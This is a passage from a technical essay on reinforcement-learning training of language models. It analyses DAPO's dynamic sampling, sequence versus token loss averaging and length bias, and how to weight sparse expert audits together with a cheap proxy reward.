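| Scattered audits at 5%, guess subtracted before weighting | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Random whole groups, 5% of all groups | 2.8% | 5.0% | 2.8% |

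When every completion is labeled, easy and hard prompts are equally likely to produce groups with all-equal rewards, which give no training signal. Under the $r/q$ rule, these groups come mainly from hard prompts, because an audited failure records the same 0 as an unread completion. Subtracting a guess of the reward before weighting makes every audited completion's recorded reward differ from an unread one's, so the share of groups that give a signal no longer depends on the success rate.

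Bay and Yearick's approximate formula for group size gives 103 completions when only 2.5% of them are audited successes, and it underestimates the size needed for rare outcomes. A project has little reason to use groups this large, because the mean-centred update already points in the right direction on average at any group size, even when the average includes groups whose recorded rewards are all equal.

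An active group usually has a single audited success under scattered audits and eight verdicts under whole-group audits, so an audit design with a higher share of active groups does not necessarily provide more training signal.

Whole-group audits work less well on easy prompts. At a 90% success rate, 43% of the audited groups are unanimous, and each one uses eight audits without changing the model, so about 17 of 40 audits are lost. Xu and Ding treat unanimous groups as a loss of information that multiplies the variance of the update by $1/(1-0.43)$, or about 1.76.

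That factor, which implies 76% more audits, seems too large. In the simplified noise measure used earlier, full labels with a leave-one-out mean give an average squared advantage of $0.09 \times 8/7$, or 0.103, including the zeros from unanimous groups. A perfect baseline, equal to the true success rate, would give 0.09, so the expert needs about 14% more audits than with that baseline. Eight successes on an easy prompt carry little information, since the perfect baseline would give each an advantage of only 0.1.

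### DAPO's dynamic sampling

The best-known remedy is to throw silent groups away and replace them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, call this dynamic sampling. Their trainer repeats the following loop:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample a group of completions for each.
2. Score every completion.
3. Discard each group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and put the others in a buffer.
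4. If the buffer holds too few groups, go back to step 1 and draw more prompts.
5. Once the buffer is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

One concern is that more prompts become fully solved as training goes on, which leaves fewer useful groups in each batch and makes the gradient smaller and noisier.

"DAPO: An Open-Source LLM Reinforcement Learning System at Scale" (March 2025) reports results for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Changes to GRPO were then added one at a time, ending with dynamic sampling, which replaces groups whose rewards are all equal. Dynamic sampling raised the score from 42% to 50%, the largest single gain. DeepSeek's earlier training of the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many training steps.

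Those steps are gradient updates, so they do not count the discarded completions. Yu and colleagues argue that total training time hardly changes, because the longest answers dominate generation time and the model needs fewer updates. However, *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a 7-billion-parameter comparison, DAPO sampled three times as many completions per step as GRPO and took about 500 seconds to generate them, against 250 for GRPO. DAPO's average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 42.9, against 42.2 for GRPO. On a Llama model, the scores were 27.8 and 26.5. The GRPO baseline already used DAPO's way of averaging the loss, so these differences should come mainly from dynamic sampling, and they are much smaller than the eight-point difference in the original ablation.

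DAPO's filter counts correct answers. A project with sparse audits cannot do this, so it would have to filter on recorded rewards instead. At a 1% audit rate and a 50% success rate, it would draw about 25 groups for each one it kept. Filling a batch of 512 groups would take about 13,000 groups and 104,000 completions, of which the expert would read about 1,040. At a 5% audit rate, the same batch would take about 22,000 completions and 1,100 audits. The expert reads about two completions per kept group at both rates, so lowering the audit rate mostly increases the number of completions the project must generate.

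### New prompts or the same prompt again

Two different procedures are called dynamic sampling. DAPO's algorithm draws new prompts until the batch is full. Xu and Ding describe dynamic sampling as sampling the *same* prompt until its completions include a success and a failure. This second procedure changes what training maximizes.

Let $u(x)$ be the expected update from one group for prompt $x$, counting silent groups as zero, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that the group is active. When the trainer replaces silent groups with groups for new prompts, the expected update per kept group is

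$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[u(x)]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\Phi(x)]}.$$

The denominator is a single number for the whole training set, so dividing by it changes the update's length but not its direction. If every prompt has a 50% success rate, the update becomes about 5.5 times as long at a 5% audit rate and about 25 times as long at a 1% rate.

If the trainer instead regenerates the group for the same prompt until it is active, the expected update is

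$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{u(x)}{\Phi(x)}\right].$$

Each prompt's update is now divided by the prompt's acceptance probability, so prompts that rarely produce an active group gain weight. With full labels and groups of eight, the weight of a prompt solved 5% of the time increases by a factor of 2.9 relative to that of a prompt solved half the time.

Auditing only a few completions makes the reweighting stronger and tilts it toward hard prompts. When audited successes are rare, $\Phi(x)$ is close to $Gqp$ and $u(x)$ is proportional to $\nabla p$, so $u(x)/\Phi(x)$ is proportional to $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$. At a 5% audit rate, the reweighting increases the weight of a prompt solved 10% of the time by about 8 times as much as that of a prompt solved 90% of the time. With full labels, it increases both equally. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*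 (2025) finds a similar objective, close to $\log p$, for training that samples until it finds correct answers. A team might want this emphasis on hard prompts, but it should choose it deliberately.

Xu and Ding calculate the cost of sampling one prompt, one completion at a time, until both outcomes have appeared. If the first completion succeeds, the wait for a failure averages $1/(1-p)$ further samples. If it fails, the wait for a success averages $1/p$. The expected total is

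$$p\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-p}\Big) + (1-p)\Big(1+\frac1p\Big) = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

The average number of completions needed is 3 at a 50% success rate and about 10 at 10%. For audited successes, $qp$ again replaces $p$, so a prompt solved half the time needs an average of 40 completions at a 5% audit rate and 200 at a 1% rate. The trainer needs a cap because the loop would never end on a prompt that the model never solves.

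*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) samples the same prompt repeatedly by design. Its lead over GRPO was much larger on a set of hard prompts, each with one or two successes in its first 16 attempts, than on a moderately difficult set. The paper also found that DAPO hurt performance on easy prompts, and suggests that DAPO discards too many of them. This can be only part of the explanation, because a group whose rewards are all equal gives no reward gradient even if it is kept.

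### Keeping silent groups in the average

The simplest remedy is to keep every group and divide the summed updates by the number of groups sampled. The length of each step then depends on how much the expert found. With 100 groups and a 1% audit rate, a batch averages about four active groups, but some batches have eight, and about 2% have none.

If the trainer divides by the number of *active* groups instead, the expected direction stays the same, but the noise increases. The only audited success in a batch with one active group then gets eight times the weight of each success in a batch with eight active groups.

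Discarding silent groups also strengthens the reward signal relative to a KL penalty. The signal grows by the factor of 5.5 or 25 given above, while the penalty, averaged over the kept groups, stays about the same size. DAPO avoids this problem because it has no KL penalty. A project that uses one should either leave silent groups in the average or retune the penalty coefficient.

Leaving groups with equal recorded rewards in the batch does not fix the small gradients that DAPO addresses with dynamic sampling. But a larger batch fixes them equally well, because dynamic sampling also has to generate the extra groups. The advantage of dynamic sampling is that it automatically adjusts the batch size to yield a fixed number of active groups.

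### A baseline carried over from earlier steps

Xu and Ding's method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), does not use groups. It samples one completion per prompt and subtracts a running estimate of that prompt's success rate from the reward. The estimate is based on counts of past successes and failures, and older counts lose weight faster when the model has changed more since it last answered the prompt. SPO uses the estimate from before the current result, so the baseline does not depend on the completion it is applied to. It then normalizes the advantages across the whole batch and picks uncertain prompts more often.

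One experiment compared SPO with GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, using the same number of completions per step. When the model gave 32 answers to each problem and only the most common one counted, SPO averaged 63.8% on five mathematics competitions and GRPO averaged 60.4%. The average accuracy of individual answers was almost the same, at 56.0% for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO. In a smaller test, performance dropped severely when SPO's running estimate was removed as the baseline, which suggests that the baseline matters more than the absence of groups.

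This approach suits scattered audits, because it can use an audited completion even if no other completion in its group was audited. It supplies the guess $b$ that the project subtracts before dividing by $q$. The estimate must be updated only with the raw verdicts on audited completions, not with weighted rewards. Recording unread completions as failures would drive the estimate for a prompt solved half the time towards 2.5%. Using the weighted reward of 20 would be worse, because the estimate could exceed 100%. Starting from four successes and four failures, SPO's update rule would discount both counts to 3.5, add 20 to the successes and add $1 - 20 = -19$ to the failures, which gives an estimated success rate of 294%.

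SPO's start-up phase is a bigger obstacle. SPO labels eight completions per prompt before training begins, and Xu and Ding found that training was unstable at first without this step. Labeling the roughly 14,000 English prompts in the DAPO training set this way would take about 112,000 audits. At a 5% audit rate, each of their batches of 2,048 completions would need about 100 audits, so the start-up phase would use as much expert time as about 1,100 training steps. A project that relies on an expert for audits would have to pool similar prompts and estimate one success rate for each pool. SPO also divides by the current batch's standard deviation, which is risky when a few verdicts have very large values.

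### Stopping early and reusing old successes

Other methods vary the number of completions per prompt. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called SARA that checks the results while a group is still growing. It keeps the prompt once both outcomes have appeared and stops sampling when a mixed group looks unlikely. After $n$ identical outcomes in a planned group of eight, the estimated chance of a mixed group is $(8-n)/9$. Sampling stops when this estimate falls below 0.45, which happens after four identical outcomes.

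On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SARA averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 54.0% for dynamic sampling and 46.5% for ordinary GRPO. It used 22% fewer completions than dynamic sampling. When combined with a method that predicts which prompts will give mixed groups, SARA scored 54.9% with 67% fewer completions. These are small experiments on a single GPU, and the rule assumes that every completion gets a 0/1 reward.

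With scattered audits, SARA would drop good prompts because nobody had audited their first few completions. At a 50% success rate and a 5% audit rate, the first four completions all have a recorded reward of 0 about 90% of the time.

The rule makes more sense as a guide for the expert when a project audits whole groups. The expert could read completions in random order, stop when two verdicts differ or the first four agree, and leave the unread completions out of the group. On a prompt solved 90% of the time, this takes an average of 3.6 audits per group instead of eight. With 0/1 verdicts, stopping early changes how much each prompt counts but not the average direction of its update, because the typical success and the typical failure stay the same. With graded verdicts, stopping based on the grades can also bias the direction.

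Zhang and colleagues' method, AR3PO, samples in stages and stops at the first correct answer. If all eight answers are wrong, it replaces one with a correct answer from an earlier step. With full labels on a Qwen model, it scored about the same as DAPO (43.1 against 42.9), which used 4.2 times as many completions.

Reusing a stored success takes no further expert time, which helps when each verdict is expensive. But the version that scored best uses the old answer only to give the current answers negative advantages. Under scattered audits, most of the current answers are unread, and at a 50% success rate nearly half of the unread ones are good. A second version, which scored almost as well (42.8), also trains on the old answer. It would use the expert's verdict directly but introduce some bias, because an earlier model wrote the answer.

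### Finding a signal in all-zero groups

Some recent methods try to learn from groups whose recorded rewards are all equal instead of avoiding them. RL-ZVP, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes it, assigns nonzero advantages according to how uncertain the model was at each token. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on such groups and found that using its own estimate of which tokens were correct outperformed RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. LENS, one of the methods compared in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), penalizes a wrong answer more when the model was more confident in it.

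All of these methods require knowing whether the group was all right or all wrong, or at least that its answers share an outcome. A trainer that treats unread completions as wrong would penalize good and bad answers almost equally. With LENS, the penalty would grow with confidence and hardly depend on correctness, so training would push the model away from confident answers in general. A project using such a method should store "unread" as a separate value and apply the method only to groups the expert has read in full.

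*Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains the model on correct answers from a stronger teacher model whenever all of its own attempts fail. Those answers stay correct whether or not anyone read the model's attempts. But at a 50% success rate and a 5% audit rate, 82% of groups have only zeros recorded, so if those zeros triggered the teacher's answers, the model would spend most of its training imitating the teacher. Using the teacher's answers only after audited failures avoids this. The project would still need an expert to confirm those answers.

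Another option is to add hints to hard prompts during training so that some attempts succeed, as *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. If a hint raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, the active share at a 5% audit rate rises from 3.9% to 18%. No hint can raise it above 34%, because the other 66% of groups contain no audit.

Methods that choose prompts in advance need similar care. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps prompts with a middling predicted success rate. A predictor trained on the zeros recorded for unaudited completions would rate almost every prompt as too hard, so it should be trained only on audited verdicts. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts whose recent groups had mixed rewards. With scattered audits, these would mostly be prompts that happened to get an audit. With full labels, the method sharply reduced the number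 of groups with all-equal rewards and sped up early learning, but its final accuracy was no better than the baseline's.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had experts do their grading before training instead of during it. The experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric, which a fixed language model then applied to every completion. Combined with an automatic measure of search quality, the rubric gave unequal rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward. Because the experts do not check the completions written during training, the result depends on how accurately the rubric still scores completions as the model changes.

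## Averaging the loss over tokens, completions or a fixed length

Each completion has a single advantage, but the loss is a sum over tokens. The number the trainer divides that sum by determines how strongly an expert's verdict acts on each token. If only one completion in a group has been audited, its length can change the strength of that verdict 20-fold.

### Three ways to divide

Let $L_i$ be the number of tokens in completion $i$. The log-probability gradient $s_i$ is the sum of the gradients of its tokens. The three common rules give these updates:

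$$g_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\,s_i, \qquad g_{\text{tok}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j L_j}\sum_{i} A_i s_i, \qquad g_{\text{fix}} = \frac{1}{GM}\sum_{i} A_i s_i.$$

GRPO originally used the first, sequence averaging. DAPO uses the second, token averaging. Dr. GRPO uses the third, fixed-length division, where $M$ is a constant such as the maximum completion length in tokens. *ARLArena* (2026), a framework for training language-model agents, describes the first two as the most common in practice.

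Only dividing the loss by a fixed length $M$ matches the policy gradient, $\mathbb{E}[r s]$, which has no length term. Because $M$ is constant, dividing by it just rescales the learning rate.

Suppose the expert audits one completion and the other seven contain 7,000 tokens in total. The table gives the number that multiplies the advantage at each token of the audited completion.

| Rule | Audited completion has 200 tokens | Audited completion has 4,000 tokens | Ratio |
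|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 1/1,600 | 1/32,000 | 20 |
| Token averaging | 1/7,200 | 1/11,000 | 1.5 |
| Fixed length, $M$ = 4,000 | 1/32,000 | 1/32,000 | 1 |

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a similar case in a model that lists the objects in crowded images. Under sequence averaging, tokens in short outputs had about ten times the weight of tokens in long ones. Short outputs were also more likely to receive positive advantages early in training, so the updates pushed the model to report fewer objects. A fixed divisor removed the difference in weight.

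"Token averaging" can refer to two rules. DAPO's formula divides by the number of tokens in one group and then averages over prompts, while *ARLArena* divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. In a batch of 800 completions that average 1,000 tokens, lengthening one completion from 200 to 4,000 tokens lowers its per-token weight by about 0.5%. The batch version is therefore close to fixed-length division, except that its steps shrink as the model's answers get longer. The group version also gives less weight to prompts with long answers.

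### What sequence averaging maximizes

To find the bias, take a fully labelled group with mean-centring. As in the earlier proof for mean-centring, separate completion $i$'s own reward from the other rewards in the group mean, but now multiply by $s_i/L_i$ instead of $s_i$ before averaging. The length is a property of the completion, so $r/L$ behaves like any other reward and $\mathbb{E}[r_i s_i/L_i] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r/L]$. The other completions' rewards are independent of completion $i$ and average to $J$, the prompt's mean reward. Each of them contributes a multiple of $J\,\mathbb{E}[s/L] = J\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[1/L]$, which is generally not zero. The expected update is

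$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{seq}}] = \frac{G-1}{G}\Big(\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac rL\Big] - J\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1L\Big]\Big).$$

This is the policy gradient for an effective reward of $(r-J)/L$, with $J$ held at its current value. At a 50% success rate, the effective reward in units of 1/4,000 is +10 for a 200-token success, +0.5 for a 4,000-token success, −0.5 for a 4,000-token failure and −10 for a 200-token failure. Lengthening a short failure to 4,000 tokens therefore raises the effective reward by 9.5 units, compared with 1 unit for turning a long failure into a long success.

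Liu and colleagues described both effects when they proposed Dr. GRPO: sequence averaging favours brevity among successes and length among failures.

The bias can also rank two methods for solving the same problem in the wrong order. Suppose the model knows several methods and succeeds half the time overall. A 200-token method that works 40% of the time has an average effective reward of $-0.1/200 = -0.0005$. A 4,000-token method that works 10% of the time has $-0.4/4{,}000 = -0.0001$, so the update favours the worse method. The same thing happens when both methods beat the average. A 200-token method that works 60% of the time gets +0.0005, while a 4,000-token method that works 90% of the time gets only +0.0001.

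Sequence averaging doesn't make every answer longer. If completions of length $L$ succeed at rate $p_L$, their average effective reward is $(p_L - J)/L$. When success is unrelated to length, $p_L$ equals $J$ and the average is zero at every length. Failures then grow longer only if the model can respond to signs that an attempt is failing, for example by continuing to write after it reaches a dead end.

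Two papers reach similar conclusions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in GRPO because successes and failures contribute about equally to each step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole completions. *Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct answers are longer than incorrect ones. The formula gives the same condition if completions have just two possible lengths, but only approximately if they have more.

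In practice, incorrect answers are usually longer than correct ones. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) measured answer lengths on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,518 tokens when correct and 11,519 when incorrect. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the averages were 529 and 1,107. Harder problems probably explain part of the gap, since they need longer answers and models fail them more often. So when *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds longer incorrect answers in a model trained with sequence averaging, the averaging rule need not be the cause.

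Fatemi and colleagues also object to the Dr. GRPO argument itself, pointing out that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum. This is a fair criticism of arguments based on the size of the loss, but the derivation above uses the expected update, so the objection doesn't affect it.

Their explanation is that a negative advantage makes every sampled token less likely, including the one that ends the answer, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing. This happens under all three averaging rules. A positive advantage has the opposite effect, and with mean-centring the two effects cancel on average when success is unrelated to length.

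Sequence averaging divides each completion's loss by its own length, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. Dr. GRPO removes this bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning practice, wrongly attributes the reduction to token averaging and recommends sequence averaging to fix it, which would introduce the bias.

### Dr. GRPO's training runs

Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on MATH problems with 0/1 rewards, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, answers kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter incorrect answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was similar. Answer lengths differed in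 the same way for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

These runs are consistent with the length-bias argument, but they don't isolate it because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs. That result shows that the method works, but it doesn't show that its averaging rule is better.

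Liu and colleagues also checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divide the loss by answer length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length and the divisor is constant.

### The noise in long completions

The main objection to fixed-length division is noise. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ΔL Normalization*, assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly uncorrelated, so the variance of $s_i$ grows in proportion to $L_i$. When they sampled 128 answers to one mathematics problem from a 7-billion-parameter model, the squared deviations from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to length.

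Their formulas imply that sequence averaging has the least noise relative to step size, while token averaging and fixed-length division have equal and higher noise. The gap depends on how much completion lengths vary. In a group with one completion of 4,000 tokens and seven of 1,000, fixed-length division needs about 25% more completions than sequence averaging for the same relative precision.

He and colleagues propose multiplying each completion's $A_i s_i$ by

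$$x_i = \frac1M\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j L_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers fixed-length division, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the least variance under their assumptions. They call the estimate unbiased for every $\alpha$ because the weights always add up to $1/M$.

The proof assumes that every completion's gradient has the same mean, whatever its length. But length is part of the model's output, and long and short completions can succeed at different rates. With $\alpha = 1$, the weights within a group are those of sequence averaging multiplied by a common factor, the harmonic mean of the group's lengths divided by $M$. The group's update therefore points in the same direction as under sequence averaging and has the same length bias. The method changes only the size of the step, which under sequence averaging shrinks as answers grow, and the weight of one group relative to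 another.

The experiments compared the rules using the same standardized advantages. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver makes a target number from given ones. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over eight answers per problem, with answers capped at 3,072 tokens.

| Rule | Countdown, 3B | Countdown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
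|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence averaging | 81.1 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 57.3 |
| Token averaging | 80.0 | 80.4 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
| Fixed-length division | 78.1 | 79.0 | 50.2 | 57.6 |
| ΔL, $\alpha = 1$ | 84.7 | 82.1 | 50.6 | 59.0 |

On Countdown, sequence averaging beat fixed-length division by 3.0 and 3.7 points. He and colleagues attribute this to answers that ran past the length limit and dominated the gradient under the other rules. On mathematics, the three standard rules scored within 0.7 points of each other. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint on the test problems, so the scores don't reflect any later decline.

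The ΔL method led by clear margins in two of the four columns. Its advantage over sequence averaging cannot come from removing a length bias within groups, since both methods have that bias. Better step sizes are a more likely reason.

### Balanced Aggregation

A different charge against token averaging comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*. They write the token-averaged update for 0/1 rewards as proportional to

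$$\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-,$$

where $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of successes and failures, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are their average gradients per token. If failures are longer, the negative term gets more weight. Huang and colleagues call this "sign-length coupling" and treat it as a bias.

This coupling is not a bias relative to the policy gradient. Average length times average gradient per token is the average of the summed gradients, so the expression equals $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, the difference in the group-standard-deviation identity. Dividing by a fixed length produces the same coupling. Huang and colleagues use a different standard, in which successes and failures should have equal weight per token.

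As evidence, they show that the policy loss stays well above zero under token averaging but close to zero under sequence averaging. At the moment of sampling, the token-averaged loss equals minus the length-weighted average advantage, so it is positive whenever failures are longer than successes. A positive loss therefore doesn't by itself show that the gradient points the wrong way.

Their method splits each group by the sign of the advantage, averages the loss over tokens within each part, and weights the two averages by the number of completions in each part. They tested it with groups of 16 completions on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six benchmarks, first at the best checkpoint and then after 500 steps.

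| Model and training set | Sequence | Token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Balanced averaging had the best final score in three of four settings and the best peak score in two. Peak scores differ by at most 1.3 points, and the scores come without error ranges. The clearest result is that Qwen3-1.7B with token averaging fell about five points from its peak late in training, on both training sets.

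### Where the experiments conflict

In *DAPO*'s ablation, token averaging raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41% to 42%. The researchers adopted it because they thought sequence averaging learned too little from good long answers and penalized long gibberish too weakly. Token averaging kept the model's entropy (the randomness of its choices) and answer length from growing too fast. But the researchers had already made three other changes, two of them aimed at overlong answers, so token averaging may have had little left to fix.

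Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 16 completions per prompt and fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate against computing time. The curve gives the ceiling that the success rate approaches in a very long run and how quickly it gets there. They compared sequence averaging with both versions of token averaging, and DAPO's version, which divides by the number of tokens in each group, had the highest ceiling. They adopted it for their recipe, ScaleRL.

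They nevertheless conclude that the averaging rule mostly affects efficiency and barely changes the ceiling. This is consistent with one rule having the highest ceiling of the three, because the differences may be small. For scale, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Other results depend on the model. In *Part I*, token averaging worked better on the base version of Qwen3-8B, and sequence averaging worked better on most datasets once the model had been tuned to follow instructions. The results for Balanced Aggregation roughly fit this pattern, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model and Qwen3-1.7B is not. But in *HISPO*, Lai-Dang and Shin (2026) trained the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, and GRPO scored higher than DAPO on four of six benchmarks. That comparison may also reflect DAPO's different clipping.

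Huang and colleagues explain the split by length. They argue that token averaging does better when lengths vary widely and successes and failures have similar lengths, and that sequence averaging does better in the opposite case. Lengths did vary more on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where token averaging had the higher peaks, but by the last step sequence averaging was ahead on one of that model's two training sets. There are only two models, and they also differ in size, earlier training and maximum answer length, so many other explanations would fit.

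By contrast, the noise formula of He and colleagues implies that token averaging becomes noisier relative to sequence averaging as lengths vary more, which fits their Countdown results. So variation in length alone cannot determine which averaging to use. Whether the long answers are worth learning from probably matters too. In the ΔL experiments, $\alpha = 0.75$, which gives long answers more weight than $\alpha = 1$, did better on mathematics and worse on Countdown. He and colleagues suggest that long answers are more informative in mathematics. Countdown answers often ran over the length limit.

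*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that practitioners often just choose the rule with the best numerical stability or the least variance. That is reasonable if a program scores every answer and the rules' results differ by only a few points. A task that needs an expert is more likely to involve long reports or large programs, where systematically favoring short successes could be harmful.

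### Length bias under random audits

Replacing $r$ with the weighted recorded reward $z$ leaves the expected update under sequence averaging the same as with full labels, including the length bias. This is because the audit draw does not depend on the completion's length, so $\mathbb{E}[z s/L]$ still equals $\mathbb{E}[r s/L]$, and the other completions' recorded rewards still average to $J$. The noise grows as it did without length division. At a 50% success rate and a 5% audit rate, the project needs about 39 times as many completions to match the precision of full labels, if length is unrelated to the verdict. The extra 25% from fixed-length division in the example above is small by comparison.

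The unaudited completions now play a different role, however. After one audited success, mean-centring gives them −2.5 each. Under fixed-length division these pushes still average to zero. Under sequence averaging each push is divided by the completion's own length, and together the seven contribute on average

$$-\frac{7 \times 2.5}{8}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac sL\Big] = -2.19\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1L\Big].$$

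This lowers the average of $1/L$, so the model learns to write longer answers. It does so because training reduces the probability of seven answers that nobody read, and reduces it most for the short ones.

The audited success pushes towards shorter answers with the same total weight, $17.5/8 = 2.19$. The two effects cancel on average if success is unrelated to length. They rarely cancel within one step, because the push towards longer answers is averaged over seven completions, while the push towards shorter ones depends on the length of a single completion.

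Balanced Aggregation doesn't help when a group has one audited success. The audited completion is then the only one with a positive advantage, so the method divides its loss by its own length. Each token in a 200-token completion again gets 20 times the weight of a token in a 4,000-token completion.

Subtracting a guess $b$ before weighting, with the trainer's centring turned off, gives unaudited completions an advantage of zero and removes their push. But under sequence averaging the guess is no longer harmless. The expected update becomes

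$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{(r-b)\,s}{L}\Big] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac rL\Big] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1L\Big],$$

and the second term vanishes only when $b = 0$ or when the average of $1/L$ cannot change.

With $b = 0$, training maximizes successes per token, so a 200-token answer that succeeds 10% of the time scores $0.1/200 = 0.0005$, while a 4,000-token answer that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.000225. With $b = 1$, training favors the longer answer even when it succeeds less often. A 200-token answer that succeeds 90% of the time scores $-0.1/200 = -0.0005$, which is worse than the −0.000225 of a 4,000-token answer that succeeds 10% of the time. Under fixed-length division, a bad guess for $b$ only reduces precision, so $b$ and the divisor should be chosen together.

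Fixed-length division makes the size of a step depend on the length of the completion the expert read. If token gradients are uncorrelated, the typical size of their sum $s$ grows with the square root of length, so an audited 4,000-token completion moves the model about 4.5 times as far as a 200-token one with the same verdict. Gradient clipping would then mainly shrink the steps that contain long audited completions, which brings back some of the length bias.

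Auditing long completions more often reduces this noise without changing the average, provided each reward is divided by its audit rate. If every audit takes the expert the same time, the best rate is proportional to the square root of length. If reading time grows in proportion to length, a uniform rate is best.

### Dividing by audited tokens only

When unaudited completions have an advantage of zero, a trainer can leave them out of the loss to save computation. This doesn't change the sum over tokens, but a program that averages over the remaining tokens will divide by just the number of audited tokens. If the batch has only one audited completion, the divisor is that completion's length, so token averaging becomes sequence averaging.

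How strong the effect is depends on how many other audits share the divisor. Suppose the others have 1,000 tokens each:

| Other audited completions | Per-token weight at 200 tokens | Per-token weight at 4,000 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/200 | 1/4,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 1/4,200 | 1/8,000 | 1.9 |
| 39 | 1/39,200 | 1/43,000 | 1.1 |

At a 5% audit rate, a batch of 800 completions contains 40 audits on average, which corresponds to the last row. But a large training run splits its batch over several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each handles 100 completions and about five audits. If each GPU divides its loss by its own number of audited tokens before the results are averaged, the second row applies. If a GPU processes one group of eight completions at a time and averages within it, about 70% of audits are alone in their group, and the first row applies to them.

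The weight of a verdict then also depends on the other audited completions on the same GPU. If a GPU has only one audited completion, of 200 tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/200. On a GPU with five audited completions of 4,000 tokens each, the weight per token is 1/20,000, a hundredth as much.

Dividing by the *number* of audited completions, and by a constant for length, avoids the length bias because the number of other audits doesn't depend on the completion's content. It still adds noise, since an audit in a batch with 30 audits counts for more than one in a batch with 50. If the rewards have already been divided by $q$, it also corrects for the audit rate a second time. Their sum should be divided by all 800 completions, and dividing it by the 40 audited ones makes the step 20 times too large.

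The safe divisor is the number of completions sampled across all GPUs, audited or not, times the constant $M$. At these numbers, a GPU receives no audits on about 5% of steps. With this divisor, that GPU contributes zero to the update, whereas dividing by audited tokens would mean dividing zero by zero.

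## Combining audits with a cheap reward that every completion gets

Few projects would rely on audits alone. A program can run submitted code against some tests, or a judge model can grade a report, and either one scores every completion for almost nothing. This proxy reward $h$ can be wrong, so the expert's audits have to correct it. Simply replacing $h$ with the expert's verdict wherever there is one would leave most of each proxy error in place, as with the predicted rewards discussed earlier. Dividing the correction by the audit rate fixes this:

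$$z = \begin{cases} h + (r-h)/q & \text{if the expert audited the completion,}\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a given completion, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid x,y] = h + q\cdot\frac{r-h}{q} = r.$$

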